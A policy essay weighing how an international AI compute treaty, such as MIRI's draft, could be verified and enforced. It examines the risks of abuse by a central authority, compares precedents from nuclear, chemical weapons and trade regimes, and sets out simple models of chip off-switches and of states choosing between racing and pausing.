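The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would require developers to show the authority's technical body all their code and training data for any run above 10²² FLOP, and to hand over copies of the model, including the finished version, on request. The technical body could permit some runs above the usual ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP for uses that its head considered safe, unless a member of the governing council vetoed them.

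A small staff would therefore know everyone's methods and could hold copies of the best new models anyone could legally train. If the ceiling is low enough, none of these models should be close to superintelligence. The draft also requires the body to log access to the data and forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices from the training site. These rules would make theft harder, but they would do little to stop a director from ordering the staff to misuse models they already held.

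### Who could check it?

Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their successors then softened the system. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan attributes the softening mainly to the existence of freer countries. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system.

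A totalitarian government can shut out such influences, as North Korea has done, but it then falls behind its neighbours and may become weak enough for them to overthrow. A world government would face neither danger, because its officials would have no better society to compare with their own and no rival could overtake it if it stagnated.

In a 2008 post on the economics website Econlib, Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more, though he said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that ordinary people could not escape a world government's policies by moving abroad.

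An authority limited to AI would leave most of these outside checks in place. Countries would keep their own laws, newspapers and armies, and most people could still compare governments and move. The exception is the people it regulates most closely. If the whole world bans research into more efficient training methods, a researcher who thinks the ban has gone too far can't move to a country that allows the work.

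According to Caplan, Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger was what it might become later. Which of them is right depends on whether a government with no outside rivals can be restrained from within.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney is more hopeful about this. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people are insecure both when nobody rules over states and when one ruler has too much power over them. He describes a third option, in which members restrain both each other and their common government. His main example is the United States before the Civil War. In 1788 James Madison calculated that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, while the state militias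 would have nearly half a million. The states could therefore protect themselves from the federal government without a foreign power's help.

An AI authority with inspectors but no army would be in a similar position. But Madison's calculation holds only if each soldier is roughly as dangerous as any other. An authority that could use advanced AI to disable its members' weapons might need only a few hundred staff to overpower those members.

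### How long would a failure last?

Kant expected a universal despotism to collapse, but Caplan thinks a totalitarian world government could survive because it would have no competitors. Bostrom warns that a world government captured by an ideology or interest group might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

Suppose an authority has a 1% chance each year of becoming abusive. If it can never recover, it has a 26% chance of being abusive after 30 years and a 63% chance after a century. If an abusive authority instead has a 10% chance of being reformed each year, it will be abusive only about 9% of the time in the long run. If the yearly chance of reform is 0.1%, that share rises to about 91%. Being able to correct an authority therefore matters as much as choosing a good one.

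Technology might make reform less likely. Kant expected collapse because he thought a government loses control over long distances, but cameras and AI could help it keep control. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI reports suspicious behaviour to human officers. If this cost about $140 per person a year, he calculates, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of global output. He presents it as a possible defence against inventions that would let individuals destroy cities, but admits that a despotic regime could use the same system to prevent rebellion. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

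Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would prolong a dictatorship much, because totalitarian governments had little trouble with the public without it. The threat to them came from secret sceptics among their own officials. He worries more about technology that could test officials' loyalty or keep a dictator alive indefinitely. AI systems that obeyed every order could also prolong a dictatorship if they replaced the officials.

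### How abuse could begin

One member could use the authority for its own purposes, such as spying, long before anyone planned a dictatorship. In 1999 American officials told *The New York Times* that US spies had worked undercover on the UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. An AI inspectorate would be at least as attractive to spies, because its staff would visit the world's most valuable laboratories.

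The staff might also run the authority for their own benefit. They would understand the tests better than the governments supervising them, and many would lose their jobs if the restrictions ended. They could exaggerate dangers without telling an outright lie, because nobody can say exactly how much computing power is safe.

Even honest officials could widen the mandate. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. A division of the technical body could change the definition of restricted research, subject to the council's veto. It would need this power because a new method could make the original rules useless. But Scher and colleagues mention brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and efficient consumer hardware as areas that might have to be added. These additions could each be reasonable,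 but together they would extend the agency's supervision from data centres to neuroscience and home computers.

An authority could also enforce fair rules unfairly. If 50 laboratories break a minor rule each year and inspectors have time to pursue five, the inspectors can choose which five. MIRI's draft would give them considerable leverage, because it treats any unauthorised AI development above the limits as aimed at superintelligence. It also allows lighter monitoring of sensitive sites such as military data centres. This would make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but Scher and colleagues concede that it could look unfair.

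### Watching AI researchers

The draft's most intrusive powers are in Article IX, which covers checking that nobody does forbidden research. Each country would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and give people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they had made by accident.

As part of international checks, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in related areas. Each interviewee's own government could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. The authority could also monitor these people's employment and place American and Chinese auditors inside organisations it considered high-risk, including former AI laboratories.

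Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of the people it covered, it would cast suspicion on 50 innocent people among the companies' technical staff, 700 among conference attendees, and 100,000 of every ten million people with basic knowledge. As algorithms improve and dangerous research requires less hardware, the authority would have reason to monitor the larger groups.

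Article IX requires those who compile its reports to keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, but Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Those two governments would learn where the world's best AI researchers worked and what they said in interviews. Supervision by the home government might protect an American interviewed by Chinese officials, but it would not reassure a dissident who mainly feared their own government.

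The treaty would also ban teaching and publishing prohibited research. The drafters leave the penalties to each country and say they should be proportionate, but in a footnote they suggest that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

They also cite a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped former Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful work so that they would be less tempted to help other countries build weapons. An AI treaty that relied more on paying researchers to do other work and less on interviewing them would give officials fewer powers to abuse, though it wouldn't stop someone who wanted to build a superintelligence for reasons other than money.

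The draft treaty would override confidentiality agreements and offer asylum to whistleblowers who reported treaty violations or serious risks of human extinction. An auditor who discovered that colleagues were using interviews to find political opponents would be protected only if this counted as a violation. The treaty could easily close this gap by protecting anyone who reported abuse by the authority itself.

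### Would power be more concentrated without a treaty?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers, but argue that the current course is far more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. If a private company built a superintelligence it could control, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" might gain unrivalled economic, military and technological power. Preventing this, they argue, would give the world time to create suitable institutions.

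The comparison is fair, because an authority with many member governments is less concentrated than ten people with a superintelligence. Its strength depends on how likely the second outcome is. In 2008, Caplan thought modern communications would prevent the first country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology from keeping its monopoly long enough to subdue the others.

An earlier paper by two of the same MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher, was also less one-sided. They rate the risk of a harmful "lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium for both a halt and lightly regulated private development, and as high for an American national project. They don't expect private development to stay lightly regulated for long, which brings their view closer to the draft's, but the result then depends on what governments do when they step in.

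Even if uncontrolled development is worse than a strict treaty, a lighter treaty might be better than both. Suppose that without a treaty there is a 20% chance that a small group will use superintelligence to gain lasting control of the world. A strict treaty cuts that risk to 5% but adds a 5% risk of tyranny through the institutions it creates. A lighter treaty cuts the original risk to about 7% and adds only 1%, for a total of roughly 8%, compared with 10% for the strict one. The lighter treaty might still be the worse choice overall, because it would do less to stop people from losing control of AI.

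The reply also barely addresses how the halt would end. Scher and colleagues expect that one condition for lifting the restrictions could be a cautious, globally monitored project to develop advanced AI. Somebody would have to control that project, and by then the chips would be in fewer places, possibly owned by governments. The halt would have postponed the question of who should control a superintelligence, and the delay is useful only if governments use it to answer that question.

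### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The obvious safeguard is to bar the people who inspect a site from deciding whether its owner is guilty or carrying out the punishment. This would limit the damage an inspector with a grudge could do, but it would offer much less protection if the same two governments appointed everyone involved.

A narrow mandate would make abuse easy for outsiders to recognize. An AI authority that started investigating newspapers, for example, would obviously have exceeded its mandate. But violators could exploit gaps in a narrow mandate, and closing each loophole would widen it. The members could require a new treaty for each extension, but agreeing on one might take years.

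Members could restrain the authority without a confrontation by controlling its budget. Under MIRI's draft, only council members fund the authority. A member under investigation could threaten to stop its payments, and the poorer countries subject to the rules would have no financial influence.

Voting rules have similar problems. If every member must agree, one honest government can block an abusive order, but a violator's closest ally can also block a justified one. If a majority is enough, neither can block an order alone, but the majority can use its votes against an unpopular member. Baruch wanted to remove the veto only for punishing atomic violations, which would have limited this risk to one subject.

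Emergency powers often have expiry dates. For example, the head of the draft's technical body can make changes that last thirty days, but the article that allows this doesn't expressly stop the head from issuing the same change again on day 31. If the whole authority had an expiry date, governments would be tempted to cheat shortly before it, as in a repeated game with a known last round.

Courts can protect the innocent, but slowly. In 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a sanctions list without a hearing as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and states had to freeze his assets. The European Court of Justice ruled in his favour in 2008, and the committee removed his name in 2012. A laboratory that the authority wrongly closed might not survive an eleven-year wait. Courts could protect it by suspending the order while they considered the case, but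 a violator with 1,000 chips could then finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP by delaying the authority for only about twelve days.

Leaving armed force with the members, as the early United States did, is probably the strongest protection against a tyrannical central enforcer. It also protects members who defy lawful orders. In 1832 South Carolina declared a federal tariff void within its borders and began to raise troops. Congress authorised the president to use force against the state but also lowered the tariff.

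### Checks that also stop enforcement

These safeguards all make it harder for the authority to act, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose several independent bodies must approve an order against a state. Each approves 90% of justified orders and 30% of abusive ones:

| Bodies that must approve | Justified orders approved | Abusive orders approved |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | 90% | 30% |
| **Two** | 81% | 9% |
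| **Three** | 73% | 2.7% |
| **Five** | 59% | 0.2% |

Only the authority with a single check would approve enough justified orders to reach the 83% needed for deterrence in the starting case for MAIM, but it would also approve almost a third of abusive orders. An authority with three checks would reach 83% only if each body approved more than 94% of justified orders.

The protection depends on the bodies being independent. If there is a 10% chance that one government secretly controls all three and can get any order through, the share of abusive orders approved rises from 2.7% to about 12%. Adding more bodies would hardly help, because the same government might control those too.

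A better design would match the checks on an order to the damage it could do. One body might be able to pause a training run for two weeks, with compensation if the suspicion proved false, while all three would have to approve the destruction of a data centre. Most mistakes would then be reversible. But a state that ignored the pause would gain two weeks while the other bodies deliberated, and an authority that wanted to ruin a company could repeatedly pause its work.

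### Who answers for sabotage?

Supporters of a central authority can make much the same complaint about mutual sabotage, because it also gives a few organisations, the intelligence services and cyber commands of two or three states, the power to stop everyone else. If the United States and China decided which AI projects could continue, the roughly four fifths of the world's people who live elsewhere would have no say. Chinese voters couldn't remove the officials responsible, and American voters would struggle to judge operations their government kept secret.

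These services could also use the skills needed to break into a foreign data centre to steal trade secrets or shut down a power grid. And if an anonymous attack wrecks a company's permitted project by mistake, the company has nobody to sue and no procedure for claiming compensation.

Mutual sabotage preserves the rivalry that Kant valued. If an American or Chinese agency abused its power, its counterpart in the other country would have good reason to expose or obstruct it. This rivalry protects the great powers much better than it protects other countries. The two strongest states could quietly leave each other's projects alone and sabotage those of any newcomer. They would then be acting like the alliance of 70 against 30, but with no treaty to restrain them.

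Caplan thinks that a world divided among a few totalitarian states could also be very stable, as in George Orwell's *1984*, because officials in each state would see only the same misery abroad. He thinks a larger number of independent countries would be safer, because one of them would be more likely to become free and make the others look bad. A standoff between two or three AI powers would offer this protection only if they left other countries enough independence to develop differently.

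Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lock-in as medium under threats of sabotage, the same rating they give a halt. Such threats would probably also lead to surveillance like Article IX's. A government that expected foreign sabotage would have to treat its own AI researchers as possible agents, and could interview them, track their jobs and place informers in their laboratories with no treaty to limit it.

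## International verification with national enforcement

In a hybrid design, an international body finds out what a state has done, and national governments handle any coercion. A state is more likely to admit inspectors who answer to many countries than officials from a rival, and other governments are more likely to believe those inspectors. But only governments have the customs officers, hackers and aircraft to stop a determined violator. Because the inspectors have no army, they also can't take over a country, however corrupt they become.

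This leaves open who decides, after the inspectors report, whether a state broke its promise and how to respond. States have handled this in various ways in other fields, and most of their arrangements broke down at this step or just after it.

| | Who finds the facts | Who decides on a response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear safeguards** | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The agency's board, then the UN Security Council | UN members |
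| **Iran deal, 2015–2025** | The IAEA, or any party that believed there was a serious breach | Nobody, since sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted | UN members |
| **Chemical weapons** | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | The treaty's members, and the Council in grave cases | Members |
| **World trade** | A panel of trade experts | All members, who can reject a ruling only unanimously | The country that won the case |
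| **Iraq, 1991–1998** | UN inspectors | The Council, on paper | The United States and Britain |

### A report that waits for votes

The IAEA's inspectors answer to a board of 35 governments. If the board finds that a state has broken its commitments, the agency's statute requires the board to report this to the Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that in practice the board can choose when to report. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in breach for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The board then put off its report three times.

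The IAEA board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, 15 months after the finding. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 23 governments voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained.

Russia and China can also veto any Council action on the report. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts this with 2006, when the board also reported Iran. The Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. The procedure was the same in 2026, but Russia and China were no longer willing to cooperate. Better evidence would probably not have changed their minds, because they objected that the referral had no legal basis and politicized a technical question.

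### Sanctions that return by default

The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had tried to get round the veto. The Council lifted its sanctions when it endorsed the deal, but any party could bring them back by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". As the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* explains, the old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. It had 30 days to do so. A permanent member could veto that resolution but not the return of the sanctions.

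France, Germany and Britain gave notice in August 2025. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted. United Nations records show that nine members voted against and two abstained. A later attempt that month also failed. The sanctions returned at the end of September without any member needing to use a veto.

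One government's belief that Iran had violated the deal was enough to trigger this mechanism, known as snapback, without a neutral finding. In this case the main facts were clear, because the IAEA had verified that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits. Where the facts were less clear, the same mechanism would let one suspicious government punish a state that had complied.

Automatic sanctions still need people to apply them, so Russia and China could obstruct again at that stage. They say the move was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. In September 2026, Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported that the committee overseeing the sanctions had not met in the year since its revival. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026), the committee had no chair,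 and Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, which 11 Security Council members had supported. Western governments still regard the sanctions as binding on every country.

An automatic embargo on AI chips would be more fragile than the sanctions on Iran, which can hurt Iran even if Russia and China ignore them. A chip embargo fails if one of the few suppliers keeps selling.

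The sanctions also made it harder to see what Iran was doing. Iran said it would suspend an arrangement for new inspections it had reached with the IAEA weeks earlier. Inspectors have since visited the Bushehr power plant but none of the bombed sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency can't rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared nuclear material.

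### An inspection nobody has asked for

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, protects inspections from a veto better than any of the others. A member can demand a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory at short notice. The OPCW's executive council of 41 governments then has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

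No member has ever demanded such an inspection, probably because the accuser has a lot to lose if the inspectors find nothing. For example, a government might be 70% sure that a site is making chemical weapons, and expect inspectors to find the evidence 60% of the time if it is there, since the owner has a few days to clean up. The inspection would then have only a 42% chance of finding evidence. If it found nothing, there would still be a 48% chance that the site was making weapons, but other governments would probably treat it as cleared. The accuser might also have revealed how its spies work.

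The convention's worst failure was in Syria, which joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. After a suspected chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets within a week, before OPCW inspectors had reached the site. The OPCW did not formally attribute the attack to the Syrian air force until January 2023.

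In June 2018 a majority of the OPCW's members got around the Russian veto by giving the organization its own power to identify who was responsible for an attack. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. An inspectorate's members can therefore sometimes keep its fact-finding going when the Security Council is deadlocked, though in this case they had few ways to punish Syria.

### Retaliation by permission

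The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the best example of a hybrid in which a ruling takes effect by default. A panel hears one country's complaint that another has broken trade rules. Its ruling stands unless every member, including the country that won, votes to reject it. If the loser doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the winner can ask permission to impose tariffs, which arbitrators limit to match the harm it has suffered. In 2019 they allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year because of subsidies to Airbus. A year later they allowed the European Union to put tariffs on about $4 billion of American goods a year because of subsidies to Boeing. The two sides suspended these tariffs in 2021.

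Retaliation works much less well for weak states. Antigua won a case against the United States over online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators let it retaliate by up to $21 million a year. It has never done so, because a tiny island can hardly hurt the American economy. Capping retaliation at the victim's loss is also a weakness by the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, because a violator that gains more than its victim loses still gains overall. For a superintelligence, such a cap could not be set, because nobody could calculate the equivalent harm.

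The WTO's system for settling disputes broke down when the United States refused to approve new judges for the WTO's appeals court. In December 2019 the court fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case. A country that loses a dispute can now block the ruling by appealing to a court that can't hear the appeal. Russia and China did much the same to the Iran sanctions committee. In both cases, countries obstructed enforcement by keeping posts empty, without having to overturn a decision.

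### Bombing on an inspectors' report

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a commission of inspectors, UNSCOM, to oversee the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. On 15 December 1998 its head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully. The United States and Britain began four days of air strikes the next day, while the Council was still discussing his report. The two governments argued that earlier resolutions authorized the strikes, but Russia and China disagreed.

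The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let inspectors back in until November 2002. This looks even worse in hindsight because, by Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The bombing punished Iraq for obstructing inspections, but it also ended the only process that could have shown that Iraq had little left to hide.

### From suspicion to force in MIRI's draft

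The treaty that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025 borrows from several of these arrangements. Article III creates an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy, approves inspections and appoints the head of a technical body for up to two four-year terms. The technical body tracks chips, checks how their owners use them, and proposes changes to the compute limits and other rules. The Council needs consensus to initiate action, but any one member can veto the technical body's decisions.

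Other powerful countries might join the Executive Council later. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the treaty. It already does this for its nuclear facilities, through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

Under Article X, the United States and China would also each run their own verification, using their intelligence agencies and everything the technical body collects. Each government would draw its own conclusions from the shared evidence. This gives each a check on the inspectors, but there may never be a single agreed finding.

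A suspicion would pass through these stages under Articles X to XII:

1. A government raises its concern with the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.
2. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the government, it can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees, the host has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
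3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective action, meaning sabotage or force to stop the forbidden work.
4. Any party can take protective action on "credible evidence" that a state is building a superintelligence or is about to. It doesn't need the Council's recommendation.

Protective action has to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, a state should first try measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not use an attack to take territory or change a government. It also has to publish a statement giving the action's purpose, its target and the conditions for stopping. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

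The published statement would remove one cause of accidental war, because the victim would know who had attacked it and what the attacker wanted. But a state that had secretly corrupted a training run would ruin its own method of sabotage by announcing it. The draft lets the state delay the statement until security permits, which might never happen.

The exception for emergencies is also wide. Scher and colleagues hope their deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for a ruling. The deadlines allow five days for an explanation and one for access, so the process could take six days even if the Executive Council decided instantly. On the drafters' figures, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips needs about 12 days to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors could interrupt it, but a cluster of 10,000 would finish in 28 hours. Almost any breach by a well-equipped state would therefore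 count as urgent.

The draft treaty presents protective action as self-defence under the UN Charter. Most of it would legally count as preventive rather than pre-emptive, and a treaty can't waive the rights of countries that haven't signed it. Still, a promise by both the United States and China not to retaliate would matter a great deal to a third country. If the two agreed that the third country was cheating, they could inspect it within a day and cut off its chips. The Executive Council would act much like a central authority over every country except those two.

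### When one council member accuses the other

Suppose Chinese intelligence believes the United States is conducting a forbidden training run at a military data centre. China raises its concern. The American government acknowledges it in time and answers within five days that the site is used only for weather modelling.

If China asks for an inspection, the United States can block it, because an inspection needs consensus, the United States is half of the Executive Council, and the draft doesn't stop an accused member from voting. The United States can also block any ruling that it broke the treaty and any recommendation to act against it. But Article XII doesn't require a ruling, so China can decide for itself that its evidence is credible and sabotage the data centre.

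The United States would then say the attack was unnecessary, so the promise not to retaliate didn't apply. When the Executive Council reviewed the attack, China could block any criticism of it. Each government could therefore block inspections of its own sites, verdicts on its own conduct and censure of its own attacks. Between the two countries that matter most, the hybrid would become mutual sabotage under agreed rules. Scher and colleagues more or less accept this, writing that no agreement can stop a party from doing what it thinks its security requires.

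The rules would still be worth having. The two governments would agree on what was forbidden, and would have spent at least a few days talking. China would also learn something from a refused inspection, though how much depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose China thought there was a 20% chance of a forbidden project before it asked, and that a guilty government would refuse 90% of the time. If innocent governments refuse 30% of the time to protect their secrets, the refusal raises the chance of guilt to 43%. If they refuse only 5% of the time, it rises to 82%. Innocent governments would accept inspections more readily if they revealed less, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of guilt.

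The simplest fix would be to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule and let inspections go ahead unless a large majority objects, with the accused and the accuser both abstaining. With only two members, nobody would be left to object, so every accusation would lead to an inspection, up to the limit of 20 a year. Each side would have the same right to inspect the other. If more countries joined, they could vote down frivolous requests. A vote couldn't force the United States to let inspectors into a military base, but a government that refused them would be openly breaking the treaty, whereas under the present draft it would only be using its veto.

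### Leaving the treaty

A state can escape a hybrid system by withdrawing from it, as North Korea did when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions despite its withdrawal, but they did not stop the programme.

Article XV of the draft is meant to make this route useless. A state can leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must remove or disable all its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, under the coalition's supervision. After it leaves, any party can still take protective action against it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they found in earlier treaties.

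A government that wanted to build a superintelligence would be very unlikely to hand over its chips first. With 100,000 chips, it could finish a forbidden run in about three hours, so the length of the notice period matters much less than how early the chips are handed over. Enforcement then depends on whether other states would attack a country that kept its chips. If that country were the United States or China, other states would face the same problem as when one of the two accuses the other.

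### Certifying countries

Other hybrids are designed to reduce the need for force. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or projects, by checking whether their regulators met an international standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from countries that failed, and could refuse to sell them AI chips. They might have to do both to keep their own certificates.

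The proposal borrows from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments supervise air safety. The proposal's main advantage is that as more countries join, the pressure on the rest to join grows. For example, a country might face a cost of $3 billion to follow the rules and $10 billion if it lost all its foreign sales of AI goods. If certified countries buy a fifth of those exports, exclusion from their markets costs it $2 billion, so it stays out. Once they buy half, exclusion costs $5 billion and it joins, which makes staying out more expensive for the next country.

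A trade ban would hurt very large economies least, because they sell so much at home and can make more of what they need. Banning trade with China or the United States would also hurt everyone else, which is why Barrett worries that governments might not believe such threats. As more products involved AI, customs officers would struggle to tell which ones did. An excluded country could also challenge the ban at the WTO.

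The proposal's deeper limit is that it covers only civilian AI, so a country with excellent regulators could still run a secret military project. Trade restrictions would also take months or years to hurt, and the project might be finished by then. Some of the same researchers have since turned to this problem in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), which looks at how states could check one another's AI work directly. Certification seems a good way to deal with careless companies in countries that depend on trade, but not to stop a great power.

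### Off-switches in each other's chips

An off-switch would let a government stop a project without bombs or trade restrictions. It could build on the security features Aguirre wants in AI chips, which he compares to those in modern phones. Scher and colleagues mention two versions involving rival states. In one, American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's chips. In the other, chips would stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their licences.

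Both versions reverse the default, as snapback did. A government would not need anyone's permission to stop a rival's chips, so the rival could not protect itself with a veto. Article VII of the draft treaty is weaker. It mentions chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely, but the council acts by consensus, so a member could block it from disabling that member's chips.

However, either side could misuse the switch. In a quarrel over tariffs, one government might stop the chips that run the other's hospitals. Fear of retaliation would discourage this, though less if one country depended on AI much more than the other. A hacker who stole the codes could do the same damage.

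Spreading the power among more governments would help. Suppose a chip needs licences from any three of five states, and the accused always approves its own. The chip then stops only if at least three of the other four refuse. If each of them has an 80% chance of recognising a forbidden project and a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting a permitted one, and their mistakes are independent, they stop about 82% of forbidden projects and 0.4% of permitted ones. The 82% is just short of the five in six that deterrence needed in the starting case for MAIM.

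Licences would have to be short-term. A weekly licence could leave a cluster of 10,000 chips running for up to seven days after the other governments refused to renew it, long enough for several forbidden runs. Chips that stopped after a fixed number of operations would avoid this, but someone would have to design them so that the owner couldn't reset the count.

Nobody is publicly known to have built a switch that two hostile governments would trust. Scher and colleagues think current technology probably has flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, and that owners could also decline to update their chips' software. Until something better exists, they would keep inspectors on site or keep the chips switched off. The switches would have to withstand a state that owned the chip and could take it apart in a laboratory, whereas phone locks mostly have to stop thieves. The switches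 would also not affect the millions of chips already in use unless someone found and modified them.

The industry is also wary. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security risks in chips it sold to China, the company said that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any. The fear was that a switch would serve only one government. A treaty could give both sides a switch, but China would still have to trust hardware designed in the United States, or use its own and persuade the United States to trust it.

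### What a shared finding adds

Having inspectors report before states enforce a limit makes the most difference in an embargo, which needs the cooperation of governments that have no quarrel with the violator. Suppose four countries supply the chips and all of them have to join. If each has a 60% chance of joining on an accuser's word, there is a 13% chance that all four join. If an independent finding raises each country's chance to 90%, the chance that all four join rises to 66%.

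This assumes the suppliers care about the facts. Russia and China were not waiting for better evidence about Iran, and a government that profits from a violator or depends on it for protection may reject any finding. A finding is most useful for persuading undecided countries.

International verification can also isolate a state that acts on its own suspicions, though it won't necessarily stop it. When inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, the IAEA found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and the chief UN weapons inspector asked for months more to finish his work. The United States invaded in March 2003. France and Germany refused to take part, the Security Council never authorised the war, and the suspected weapons turned out not to exist. In 1990, when Iraq had indisputably invaded Kuwait, a much broader coalition formed with the Council's approval.

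Official findings can take far too long. The three governments that attacked Syria in 2018 turned out to be right about who was responsible, but official confirmation took almost five years. A state that feared a superintelligence within months would not wait that long. An AI inspectorate would have to give quick provisional judgements as well as slow final ones, and state its confidence in each.

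After an attack, someone has to verify that the forbidden work has stopped. MIRI's draft requires protective action to end when the coalition certifies this, but inspectors can certify it only if the attacked state lets them in. Iraq kept them out for almost four years after the 1998 strikes, and Iran has kept them away from its bombed sites since June 2025. As a fallback, the draft lets the attacker decide for itself when the threat is over.

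## Whether rival states would accept either arrangement

Nobody can force the United States or China to join an arrangement for enforcing limits on AI, so each will accept one only if it prefers that arrangement to the race it is already in. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it an advantage of MAIM that states can sabotage each other's projects without any agreement, but most of the measures that would make MAIM stable require one.

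### What a central authority asks of the strongest

A central authority weakens its strongest members as soon as they create it, even if no one has broken a rule. Suppose the leading country values a race at 50 and its rival values it at 20, allowing for the chance of disaster. An effective authority would raise the combined value to 100, so they could split it 60 to 40 and both gain. But the leader has to give up its lead first and receive its 60 over the following years, when the authority may be strong enough to cut its share to 45. A leader that expects this cut prefers the race, which it values at 50. Powell explains war the same way, with a rising rival in place of the authority.

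The country leading in AI could insist on a veto, which MIRI's draft treaty gives to both the United States and China. But the authority could not then act against the country best able to break the limit.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their draft agreement. They also doubt that a halt limited to one or two countries would last. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that another country would probably catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere. They admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

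### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models how afraid two governments would have to be before they stopped racing. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 and the other state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, and both states then get −C. Pausing removes that risk but slows a state down.

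Suppose two rivals are equal, W is 1, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence (0.1 on the model's scale). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6. So a government will pause if its rival does, as long as it thinks losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

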